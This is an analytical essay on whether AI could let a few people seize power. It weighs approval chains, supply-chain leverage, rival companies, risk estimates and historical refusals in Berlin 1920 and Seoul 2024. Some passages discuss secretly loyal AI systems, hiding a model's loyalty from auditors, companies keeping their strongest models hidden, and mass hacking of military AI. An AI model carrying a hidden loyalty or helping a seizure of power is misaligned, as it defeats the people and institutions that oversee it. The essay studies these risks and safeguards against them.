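Suppose a president wants police drones that only the president's office controls. The legislature has to approve the money, procurement officers have to sign a contract, and a manufacturer has to build the drones. Engineers then have to connect them to police networks, and commanders have to rewrite their procedures. Until all of this is done, the president still depends on human police.

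If 20 people each had a 5 per cent chance of blocking or exposing the project, and each decided independently, the project would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting through. With 50 people, the chance would be about 8 per cent. But officials take cues from each other, and most would think they were approving a purchase. A procurement officer may sign for cheaper policing without agreeing to what the president later does with it. Long chains of approval therefore protect a country only if some of the people in them can tell what they are approving, and secretly loyal systems would make that much harder.

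Installing the machines also takes time. In the earlier example, officers joined a coup only if they expected more than 75 per cent of the whole force to take part. If a government automated a tenth of its force each year, obedient machines alone would pass that threshold after seven and a half years. The United States would hold at least one presidential and three congressional elections in that time. After one four-year term, machines would make up 40 per cent of the force, and each officer would still need to expect about 58 per cent of the human officers to join.

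The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect the pace of adoption to depend on how quickly organizations learn to use AI, rather than how quickly laboratories improve it. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as they would be in an army. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that technologies spread less smoothly in practice than in spreadsheets and science fiction, though both authors say they have no special expertise in AI.

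War can greatly speed up the adoption of new technology. In a Techdirt article, Eli Lehrer describes how Ukrainian units order drones directly from hundreds of manufacturers, most of them small. Purchases that used to take months now take days, and new designs reach the front about a month after leaving the workbench. An emergency could remove much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on.

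A plotter doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so automating the forces near the capital and one or two security agencies might be enough. Slow adoption elsewhere would still matter after the seizure, because the new ruler would need people to keep the country running.

### What the machines need

AI systems run in data centres, which need chips, electricity, cooling and network connections. A few companies control several of these. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier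 of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips.

A robot force needs all of this, plus motors, batteries, sensors and people to repair it. Many of the motors contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China.

A refusal to supply some of these things would hurt a ruler much sooner than others (the last column gives rough estimates):

| What the machines need | Who could withhold it | When a refusal would start to hurt |
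|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and their technicians | Immediately |
| Communications | Telecoms companies and satellite operators | Immediately |
| Electricity and cooling | Power companies, grid operators and their engineers | Within hours or days, once backup supplies run out |
| Spare parts, batteries and motors | Manufacturers at home and abroad | Over weeks or months |
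| New chips | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and governments that control exports | Over months or years, because installed chips keep working |

Foreign suppliers mostly have the slower kind of leverage. If a robot force lost 3 per cent of its machines each month to wear and damage, and could not replace them, it would take almost two years to shrink by half. Even at 10 per cent a month, it would take more than six months. An embargo would be too slow to stop a seizure that succeeded in a week, but it could make the new regime much harder to sustain. The people who could act in time are mostly domestic technicians and engineers, because soldiers who occupied a power station probably couldn't run it.

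Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives some idea of how this leverage works. According to Mukunda's *Trillionaires and republics will be a toxic mix*, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, declined in 2022 to extend coverage over Crimea, which stalled a planned Ukrainian strike on the Russian fleet. Freedman's *Sovereignty for sale* (2026) describes how Russian troops had trouble operating drones and artillery when Musk later blocked them from using the service. Ukraine's access was limited again in October 2026. Internazionale's *Elon Musk alla conquista dei nostri telefoni* (2026) reports that Musk admitted limiting it, while President Volodymyr Zelensky hinted that Washington might be behind the decision. It was still unclear who was responsible after service returned.

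A supplier can hurt an army quickly. But neither army stopped fighting, and the decisions appear to have come from the company's owner, perhaps with a government's backing. In an AI-enabled seizure, the person who could cut off supplies might be the plotter.

Concentrated supply also makes a plotter's job easier in one respect, because there are fewer people to win over, but each refusal is harder to work around. Suppose a plotter needs three suppliers who have no substitutes, and each has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. The chance of getting all three is about 51 per cent. If the plotter instead needed only one of ten interchangeable suppliers, the chance of success would be about 89 per cent, even if each had only a 20 per cent chance of cooperating. The availability of substitutes matters most, so a refusal by Nvidia or TSMC would matter far more than one by any of Ukraine's small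 drone makers.

### Rivals with a reason to intervene

A company that tried to rule a country would first have to overcome its government. The East India Company is a precedent for a company with the powers of a state. It collected taxes, ran courts, minted money and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money. Mukunda recounts in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* that Britain still nationalized the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its land and army. So a government can defeat even an armed company with allies in parliament, but by then the company had ruled much of India for about a century.

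Governments today have easier ways to control a company. Freedman notes that the US military depends heavily on SpaceX, but says the government could, in an extreme case, use regulation or economic threats to force the company to comply. Large physical projects are also hard to hide. SpaceX needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, and got it in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026). The regulator approved the plan, so visibility helps only if somebody is willing to object.

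Companies can also resist governments. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon pressured it in response. Other companies have been more compliant. The newsletter *Censorship as a Service* (2026) reports that Apple and Meta removed an app and a Facebook group that tracked immigration enforcement after federal officials demanded it. The app's developer and the woman who ran the group sued, and in November 2026 the government accepted a permanent injunction against such pressure. The court checked the government only because these two people, who had far fewer resources than Apple or Meta, brought the case.

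A plotter may find competing AI companies harder to defeat than a regulator because their technology is similar to the plotter's own. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that competition makes a monopoly less likely, and that models anyone can download reduce the risk further. He also wants developers to use their AI systems to check each other's models. A plotter would then have to hide a model's secret loyalty from auditors using tools made by a competitor with good reason to expose it.

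Foreign governments have reason to stop anyone who might use AI to dominate them. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses how rivals might respond if the United States tried to shut them out of space, such as by jamming or hacking satellites, targeting them with ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. But the same governments may care very little about a self-coup in another country, and might welcome one by a friendly leader. Foreign rivalry is therefore a better safeguard against one person ruling the world than ruling a single state.

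### Estimates of the main routes

The obstacles to a company acting alone strongly affect the estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post published on 26 November. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

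Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

The obstacles would be different for the other two routes. An autocrat is less constrained by courts and opposition parties, but would have to overtake countries that, with their allies, control most of the advanced chip supply. A democratic head of government who allied with an AI company would already control the executive branch, but would still have to deal with the legislature, the courts, the next election and the company's competitors.

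The 23 per cent figure is a judgement, and the ranges around it are wide. To reach it, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Small changes to inputs like these can change the result a lot. If a route needs four steps to succeed and each has a 50 per cent chance, the route has about a 6 per cent chance. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, the route has about a 13 per cent chance.

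Someone who thought there was an even chance of both assumptions holding would count about 11.5 per cent from this scenario, before adding anything for the others. The estimate also concerns control of the whole future, which 80,000 Hours points out no single institution has today, not even the most powerful government. The 23 per cent would not include a junta of 40 generals who took over a medium-sized state, so the chance that somebody uses AI to seize one country could be higher.

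### How the obstacles could fail

Rivals are useful only while they can keep up. Cotra argues that if AI enormously accelerated AI research, a lead of the same number of months would become a much larger lead in capability. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leading company is four months ahead, so its AI is twice as capable as its nearest rival's. If automated research made progress ten times faster, capability would double ten times in four months, and the same lead would make the company's AI about 1,000 times as capable as its rival's.

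Some researchers think such an acceleration is close. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), though his lectures are mainly about AI systems taking over by themselves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build human-level AI could become a world government in practice, if it can make the AI do what it wants.

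Faster research would not immediately produce more power stations or drone factories, so a company that had to build its own army would still need suppliers and time. But 80,000 Hours suggests that a company or country far ahead in cyber offence might hack many military AI systems at once. The attacker would then avoid most of the supply chain and all of the approvals, because the military would already have bought and installed the machines. I think this is the most serious problem for the view that a plotter would need many people, though such an attack would work only if the military had automated enough of its force and defended it badly.

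A company that quickly gained a lead in AI would be more dangerous if it kept that lead secret. Cotra notes that a company could keep its most advanced AI for its own use, so that neither the government nor its competitors would know how far ahead it was. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. Without such rules, the government might not know that it needed to stop a company, even if it had the power to do so.

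An alliance between a head of government and an AI company could remove the main obstacle each faces. The company would no longer have to fear its government, and the head of government would get the best systems without having to build them. The checks that remain may be weak. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain data, which makes it hard for them to notice abuse, and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to investigate. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who doubts that checks and balances that evolved for human speed will work at the speed of AI.

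In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger that would strengthen the company further, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the attempt fails. Foreign rivalry therefore helps to remove competition at home, whereas the more hopeful view is that both should restrain anyone plotting to seize power.

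Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democracies, though he said this would take years to set up. Such oversight would make it harder for one leader and one company to form an alliance, because other governments would have to agree to the alliance or fail to notice it.

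Two leaders who formed such an alliance sooner would still face the commitment problem. Unless they had already automated most of the state, they would also need soldiers, officials and engineers to go to work on the day they seized power.

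## Whether soldiers, officials and workers could still refuse

Attempts to seize power in Berlin in 1920 and Seoul in 2024 both failed, largely because people refused to do what the plotters needed. In Berlin the army stood aside, and most of the refusal came from workers. In Seoul the attempt ended before a strike could have any effect, and soldiers' reluctance mattered much more.

### Berlin, March 1920

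The Kapp Putsch grew out of a dispute over disbanding troops. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and on 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the disbanding of two of the strongest Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of soldiers back from the war. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, refused to accept the order. On the night of 12 March, one of the two units, a brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt, marched on the capital at Lüttwitz's request. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, was to be chancellor.

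Soldiers were the first to refuse, which helped the plotters. At one in the morning Noske asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings, and all but two said they would not order their men to fire on Ehrhardt's brigade. President Friedrich Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers signed a call for a general strike and fled the city minutes before the brigade arrived.

Kapp took over the chancellery on 13 March without a fight, but struggled to find people to work for him. Several well-known conservatives turned down posts in his government, and most civil servants would not cooperate. The strike began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country by the next day. As many as 12 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, joined it. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, no newspapers appeared, and army units in the city could reach each other only by courier.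 Lower-ranking officials also went on strike.

Kapp also needed cash to pay his troops. By the usual account, the central bank refused to release 10 million marks because no authorized person had signed for them, and Ehrhardt declined to take the money by force, saying he was not a bank robber.

Kapp gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him, and he resigned the next day.

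The strike usually gets most of the credit for defeating the Kapp putsch, and probably deserves it, but many people in powerful positions were only waiting to see who would win. Most regional commanders declared for neither side, though many sympathized with the putsch. Senior officials in Berlin acted in much the same way, and in the eastern provinces the bureaucracy accepted Kapp. If he had been able to pay his men and keep the electricity on for another few weeks, more of these people might have sided with him.

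The strikers could bring Kapp down but had little say in what followed. Lüttwitz kept his full pension. In the Ruhr, where workers had taken up arms, the government sent in the army and Freikorps, including the other brigade that Noske had tried to disband. More than a thousand rebels died.

Some of the strikers' leverage disappeared long before AI. A plotter today could address the country even if every print worker were on strike. The bank could still refuse to pay, since a payment still needs someone's authorization, but one administrator may now be able to give that authorization by changing a setting in a computer system.

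### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled South Korea's National Assembly. The constitution allows the president to declare martial law, but it also allows a majority of the Assembly to lift it, so Yoon had to stop the members from voting.

| Time, 3–4 December | What people did |
|---|---|
| 22:17 | Yoon holds a five-minute cabinet meeting. Most ministers object, but none stops him. |
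| 22:27 | He declares martial law on television. |
| 22:48 | Special forces ask to fly helicopters through restricted airspace. The Capital Defense Command turns them down several times because nobody will tell it what the flights are for. |
| 22:53 | Yoon tells the deputy head of the intelligence service to help arrest politicians. By his own later testimony, the deputy refuses. |
| 23:04 | Police have blocked the Assembly's entrances. Members begin climbing the fence, some with help from citizens. |
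| 23:31 | The Capital Defense Command approves the flights. |
| 23:50 | The helicopters arrive. Staff barricade the doors with furniture. |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the building. Staff spray them with fire extinguishers. |
| 00:40–00:50 | Yoon and his defence minister order two commanders to drag the members out. |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, vote to lift martial law. |
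| 01:11 | The troops begin to leave. |
| 04:26 | Yoon accepts the vote. |

The delay over the helicopters may have been decisive. If the Capital Defense Command had approved the first request, the troops could have landed at about 23:07, almost two hours before the vote. Whoever turned the requests down only had to follow the usual procedure and ask what the flights were for, which didn't require any opinion about martial law.

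The soldiers who did arrive were slow and reluctant. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes troops hesitating in front of angry citizens who blocked them with their bare hands. It notes that younger South Koreans, including these paratroopers, grew up with films and novels about the country's years of military rule. Many of the soldiers learned where they were going only on the way. Some sent to seize the election commission's offices drove slowly and pulled in at rest stops. Others stopped at a convenience store to eat noodles, according to a report that an opposition legislator released.

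Soldiers began to leave nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon accepted it. This outcome was not inevitable. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. Yoon's plan was badly prepared, and he ordered the removal of lawmakers only minutes before they voted. A better-organized attempt might have succeeded even with the same reluctant soldiers.

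### What the Korean trials found

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly for a prolonged period, though The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection* reports that the court saw too little evidence that he had meant to extend his term. His defence minister, who received 30 years, had told military counterintelligence officials to arrest 14 leading politicians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

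The trials make some of the commanders' refusals look less impressive. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, told legislators that he had thought the order to drag members out was illegal and had kept his troops out of the chamber. But in September 2026 a court found that he had played the leading role in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to prevent the vote, according to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026). The court sentenced him to nine years, taking into account his early confession and his help to investigators.

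Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, argued that his men had gone unarmed and used no direct force. The court gave him some credit for this, but it concluded that force was not used because officers and soldiers on the spot were passive and citizens resisted. It had found that Lee himself passed on the order to remove members.

The national police chief also obeyed some orders and avoided others. He testified that he had ignored a request to track politicians' locations because it was illegal, but he was sentenced to 12 years in prison for his part in blocking the Assembly. Because each of these men complied only in part, Yoon could not have sorted them into loyal and disloyal beforehand.

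Future officers have more reason to refuse than these men did. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) reports the court's view that people who learned of the plan only that night could still be guilty if they understood its purpose and took part in the violence. Two officers who led troops at the Assembly were sentenced to 12 and 10 years (윤, *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야*, 2026). The judges who convicted the former prime minister called a coup by an elected leader more dangerous than the army's 1979 coup because it destroys people's trust in democracy and the law (The Dong-Ilbo, *Court rules Dec. 3 martial law was insurrection*, 2026).

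Judges will rule on former President Yoon's appeal in the main martial law case on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). South Korea's Supreme Court has already upheld a seven-year sentence in a related case (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). On 4 December 2026, an appeals court also sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

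### How often mass refusal succeeds

Berlin and Seoul are both famous because the plotters lost. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, uses a much wider sample of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

Chenoweth and Stephan think the number of participants explains much of the gap. The average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people can join a boycott or strike than a guerrilla army. Large crowds are also more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, and soldiers were more likely to defect when nonviolent campaigns were large.

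Chenoweth later observed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, and activists began to treat this as a rule. In 2020 Chenoweth published cautions about it, including two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. In South Korea, 3.5 per cent would be about 1.8 million people. The crowd outside the Assembly was far smaller, so the figure is little help in predicting the outcome of a single night.

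Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the data behind the main result left out many campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though people had rioted or thrown stones. In his recount, campaigns with such unarmed violence succeeded at least as often as strictly peaceful ones. The data may also miss movements that police crush before they grow large, which would make the success rates look too high.

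In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did much worse, at 8 per cent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns halved over the same period, from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population. Chenoweth blames this fall in participation, along with a reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes, more violence at the edges of protests, and governments that have learned to divide and discredit their opponents. Most of this happened before governments had much AI to use, so refusal was already becoming less effective for other reasons.

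*Joining forces* (Dahlum, 2023) records which social groups joined each anti-regime campaign between 1900 and 2013. Campaigns that drew on more groups were more likely to overthrow the regime, and the size of the protests did not explain the difference. In El Salvador, a largely peasant revolt failed in 1932. In 1944, industrial workers, public employees, peasants and the urban middle classes joined a strike that brought down the same ruler.

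Dahlum suggests two reasons. A mixed movement can disrupt more parts of the economy at once, and its members are more likely to know people inside the regime and the security forces. On average, diverse movements did not split after winning, which Dahlum considered possible because their members might agree only on removing the ruler. They were also more likely to lead to lasting democratic institutions.

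Even in a heavily automated economy, personal ties to the security forces would still count for something as long as those forces employed people.

### What makes soldiers refuse

Researchers often begin with conscription, because conscripts come from the general population and soon return to it, while career soldiers depend on the army for their living. In January 2011, Tunisia's small conscript army did not fight to save the president, and he fled. But Syria also had a conscript army that year, and its government survived thousands of desertions. South Korea conscripts most young men, but the special forces at the Assembly were mainly career soldiers, and they still hesitated.

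Ethnic ties help to explain why the core of Syria's army stayed loyal. In *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010), Theodore McLauchlin argues that a ruler who favours one ethnic group in the army makes soldiers from that group very loyal and drives the others away. Syria's president had given the most important commands to fellow Alawites, and many of the deserters were Sunni. Bahrain's monarchy went further and recruited Sunni foreigners into security forces that faced mostly Shia protesters. These recruits had few relatives in the crowd, which may be why even very large protests failed there.

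Good pay also keeps soldiers loyal, but only if they expect the ruler to stay in power and keep paying them. McLauchlin thinks armies held together by individual rewards can therefore dissolve very quickly once a revolt looks likely to win. The effect of pay is hard to separate from the effect of the expected outcome, because each soldier is also guessing what the others will do.

Rulers can get around soldiers who refuse. In May 1989, crowds in Beijing stopped the first troops sent to clear Tiananmen Square. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the armies, refused to lead his men into the city. The leadership replaced him, brought in units from other parts of the country, and sent them in with live ammunition on the night of 3 June. Xu's refusal caused some delay, but his army took part in the assault without him. He received a five-year prison sentence.

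In 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported a survey of 818 serving American troops. About four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal orders, and only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The answers are encouraging, but the respondents knew that the order in question was illegal, while the soldiers on the helicopters in Seoul had to work that out on the way.

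### Which soldiers a machine could replace

For decades, some weapons have been able to find and attack targets on their own. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot at incoming missiles once the crew has put it in automatic mode. Israel's Harpy drone searches for radar signals and dives onto the source. The US Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but do not require a person to approve every shot.

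Other drones have moved people further from the fighting without removing them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, which people operated from a distance. Large drones need far more people than small attack drones do. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took about 180 people to keep one Reaper in the air for a full day, including mechanics and the analysts who watched its video.

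Nearly all of these weapons are designed to destroy things. Yoon wanted soldiers to get into a crowded building, find particular people and carry them out alive, which is much harder for a machine. A plotter willing to kill legislators, or who needed only to frighten them into staying at home, could do more with drones. But a massacre at the start would make it harder to persuade everyone else that the new government was legitimate.

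Even if machines still need operators, they could make it much easier for a plotter to avoid people who might refuse. About 1,580 troops took part in Yoon's operation. If only one soldier in a thousand would knowingly help, an army of 500,000 would contain about 500 willing soldiers, too few for an operation of that size. If machines let each person do the work of ten, the plotter would need only 158, and 500 would be more than enough. Finding them without alerting anyone else would still be difficult.

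Obeying orders slowly is likely to be the first form of military refusal to fail. Reluctant soldiers can delay by driving slowly or stopping to eat, but drones don't. An operator in another city also cannot see that the people facing the drone are unarmed and about the age of the operator's parents. Operators could still refuse outright, but open refusal is easier to notice and punish than delay. Refusal will probably last longest among troops who have to enter and hold buildings, and among the mechanics who maintain the machines.

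### Officials and the systems that find people

Governments already use AI for police work and administration. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six systems under very different governments. People still have an essential part in all six (the last column draws on public accounts of how each one works):

| System | Country | What the software does | What people do |
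|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Records number plates and lets police search them | Run searches and stop cars |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compares passers-by with a watchlist | Decide whether to stop someone |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Picks out welfare applications for closer checks | Investigate the applicants |
| Lavender | Israel | Lists suspected militants as possible targets | Approve and carry out strikes |
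| IJOP | China | Combines personal data in Xinjiang and flags people | Question and detain them |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognizes faces on the Moscow metro | Make arrests |

The software mostly finds or sorts people, and officials then act on the results. So an official's refusal to find someone would lose its effect before other kinds of refusal. The Korean police chief could ignore the military's request for politicians' locations because the military needed his officers to trace them. With access to a system like Sfera, it might not have had to ask him.

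People who remain in the process do not necessarily check anything. Sania and colleagues found that users often failed to follow the procedures meant to ensure human oversight. In 2024, Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently. An official who approves hundreds of suggestions a day can still refuse one, but has little chance of noticing which one should be refused.

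A system divided among several organizations can be as dangerous as a centralized one. Sania and colleagues argue that when a company builds the software, one agency supplies the data and another makes the arrests, responsibility is so spread out that nobody has to answer for the result. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local American police had searched Flock's national network of number-plate cameras on behalf of federal immigration officers. An officer who looks up a number plate for a colleague may never learn the purpose of the search. South Korea's Capital Defense Command delayed Yoon's helicopters by asking the purpose of their flight, and search software can be designed with or without a requirement to give a reason.

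Officials can still refuse to buy or keep a system. Several American towns ended their contracts with Flock after reports like these. Amsterdam spent years trying to make SlimmeCheck fair, then dropped it when a pilot showed that it was still biased. But these decisions took months and were made in public, so this kind of refusal would help little once a seizure had begun.

AI can also speed up decisions so much that people hardly have time to object. In 2025 ProPublica reported that a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used an AI tool to pick out contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. The tool processed only part of each document and sometimes gave badly wrong values for contracts. Department staff reviewed the list before any contracts were cancelled, but some had only hours to defend a contract.

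Refusal will probably stay effective longest among officials whose approval has legal force, such as judges, central bankers and the people who certify elections. Even if AI could do all their paperwork, a ruler would still need their signatures. A ruler can replace officials who refuse to sign, but doing so takes time and other people can see it happening.

### Which strikes would still hurt

How easily a government could replace strikers varied a great deal before AI. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and people who had ignored the strike kept a reduced service going, and the union collapsed. But in January 2019, during a government shutdown, the absence of around ten controllers disrupted flights in the north-east, and President Donald Trump agreed to reopen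 the government the same day. He was under other pressure too, but the absences had more effect than the 1981 strike partly because no replacements were ready.

AI had not made many workers dispensable in the first two years after ChatGPT appeared. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots were widely used and saved workers some time, but had hardly changed their pay or hours. The records end in 2024, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

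Workers could lose the leverage that strikes give them well before they lose their jobs, so average effects on jobs are an imperfect guide to that leverage. An employer may keep a department of 50 people because they do better work than the software, yet get by with the software for two weeks if all 50 go on strike.

Office workers' strikes would probably fail first, especially in customer service, routine accounting and programming, where AI can already do some of the work and needs no new equipment. Strikes by people who repair power lines, load ships or nurse the sick should stay effective longer. Strikes of this sort also hurt Kapp most, because he could have held power much longer without bookkeepers than without electricity.

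Partial automation could strengthen the workers who remain. If 20 technicians run a port that once needed 500 dockers, those 20 can stop as much cargo by walking out as all 500 could. But a plotter would have fewer people to win over, as with the chip suppliers, and Dahlum's results suggest that a movement confined to one occupation is less likely to succeed.

AI may also give people who have never considered going on strike a reason to organize. In a blog post, the scholar Peter Turchin compares workers to the horses that engines replaced, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can resist, and he expects the most serious opposition from the highly educated, who have the skills and connections to organize it. He worries particularly about unemployed law graduates, since lawyers have led a disproportionate number of revolutions.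 His argument is speculative, and people with this grievance might just as easily follow someone who promised to seize power for them.

### What unions have asked for

Dockworkers have pushed most directly to keep people in jobs that matter. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents them on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated equipment and protects jobs where ports introduce new technology. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, have supported state bills that would require a trained person on board heavy self-driving trucks.

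Other unions have asked mainly for consent, pay and a say in how employers use AI. In 2025, video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA ended a strike of almost a year after winning rules on consent and payment for digital copies of their voices and movements. That same year, Britain's Trades Union Congress called for conditions on public money for AI so that workers would share the gains.

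The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published a broader list of demands in October 2025. It wants stronger bargaining rights, limits on surveillance and automated management, and a role for workers in developing AI. It also wants governments to set an example in the systems they buy, and includes protecting democracy among its aims. That comes closer than the other demands to the danger of an AI-enabled seizure of power, but the list does not address who could give orders to an automated police force.

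A rule that keeps a driver in the cab or a crane operator at the port also keeps someone there who could refuse to work for a new ruler, whether or not the union that demanded it had coups in mind. The dockworkers' contract runs until September 2030.

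## Whether business owners and investors would back a seizure

Business owners can go on strike, as workers can. In Chile in October 1972, truck owners took their own vehicles off the road, and shopkeepers and doctors joined them. Owners can also withhold credit, investment and equipment, or fund a plotter. Their choice to support or oppose a takeover has depended a good deal on when they had to make it.

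### German industry and Hitler

Henry Turner found in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that the Nazi party raised most of its money from its own followers. He had worked through company archives and private papers, and he disputed historians' long-held assumption that big business had paid for Hitler's rise. The party collected money in the street, charged admission to speeches and sold daggers and first-aid kits to its stormtroopers. According to a figure of Turner's cited in a New York Review of Books review, a single meeting in the 1930 election made a profit of 10,000 marks, about half of what the police thought an ordinary party needed for a whole campaign.

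Raico (1985) notes in *Big Business*, another review of the book, that large companies gave most of their political money to conservative and liberal parties. They distrusted the Nazis, whose propaganda attacked capitalism and singled out the chemical company IG Farben. Some executives paid individual Nazis anyway, in case the party came to power, and one from IG Farben later called such payments insurance premiums. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen was a committed supporter, but Turner thought he was not typical.

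*Betting on Hitler* (Ferguson and Voth, 2008) counted companies' connections to the Nazis rather than the amount of money business gave them. It treated a business leader as connected if he had given money to the party, Hitler or Hermann Göring, or had helped politically at an important moment, such as by signing a petition asking President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. A company was connected if such a man sat on its executive or supervisory board. Of 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange, 115 were connected. They were mostly large and made up 56 per cent of the sample's market value. Between January and March 1933 their shares rose by about 7 per cent, while the others hardly moved. Depending on the definitions and controls, the paper put the advantage of being connected at 5 to 8 per cent.

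The 56 per cent figure is easy to misread because one director could make several large companies count as connected, whatever their other directors and shareholders thought. The list also includes men who gave money at a meeting on 20 February 1933, three weeks after Hitler became chancellor. Göring told them there that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred, and they set up a campaign fund of three million marks. So Ferguson and Voth's results suggest closer ties than Turner described, but they don't contradict his finding that big business gave the party little before 1933. INET's *The German Coal Industry and the Rise of Hitler* disputes that finding. It draws on archives that earlier historians could not fully use, and argues that coal industrialists funded the party extensively, though most historians have sided with Turner.

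Companies with a link to the February meeting did about as well on the stock market as those with other Nazi ties. Many had older connections too, so the comparison is rough, but owners seem to have gained little extra by backing Hitler early. The gifts were also small compared with the possible gain. IG Farben appears to have given the most at the meeting, 400,000 marks, and Ferguson and Voth's estimates attribute 86 million marks of the later rise in its market value to its Nazi ties. With that return, a donation would be worth making even if it had only a 1 in 200 chance of mattering, so it is weak evidence that the donor wants a dictatorship.

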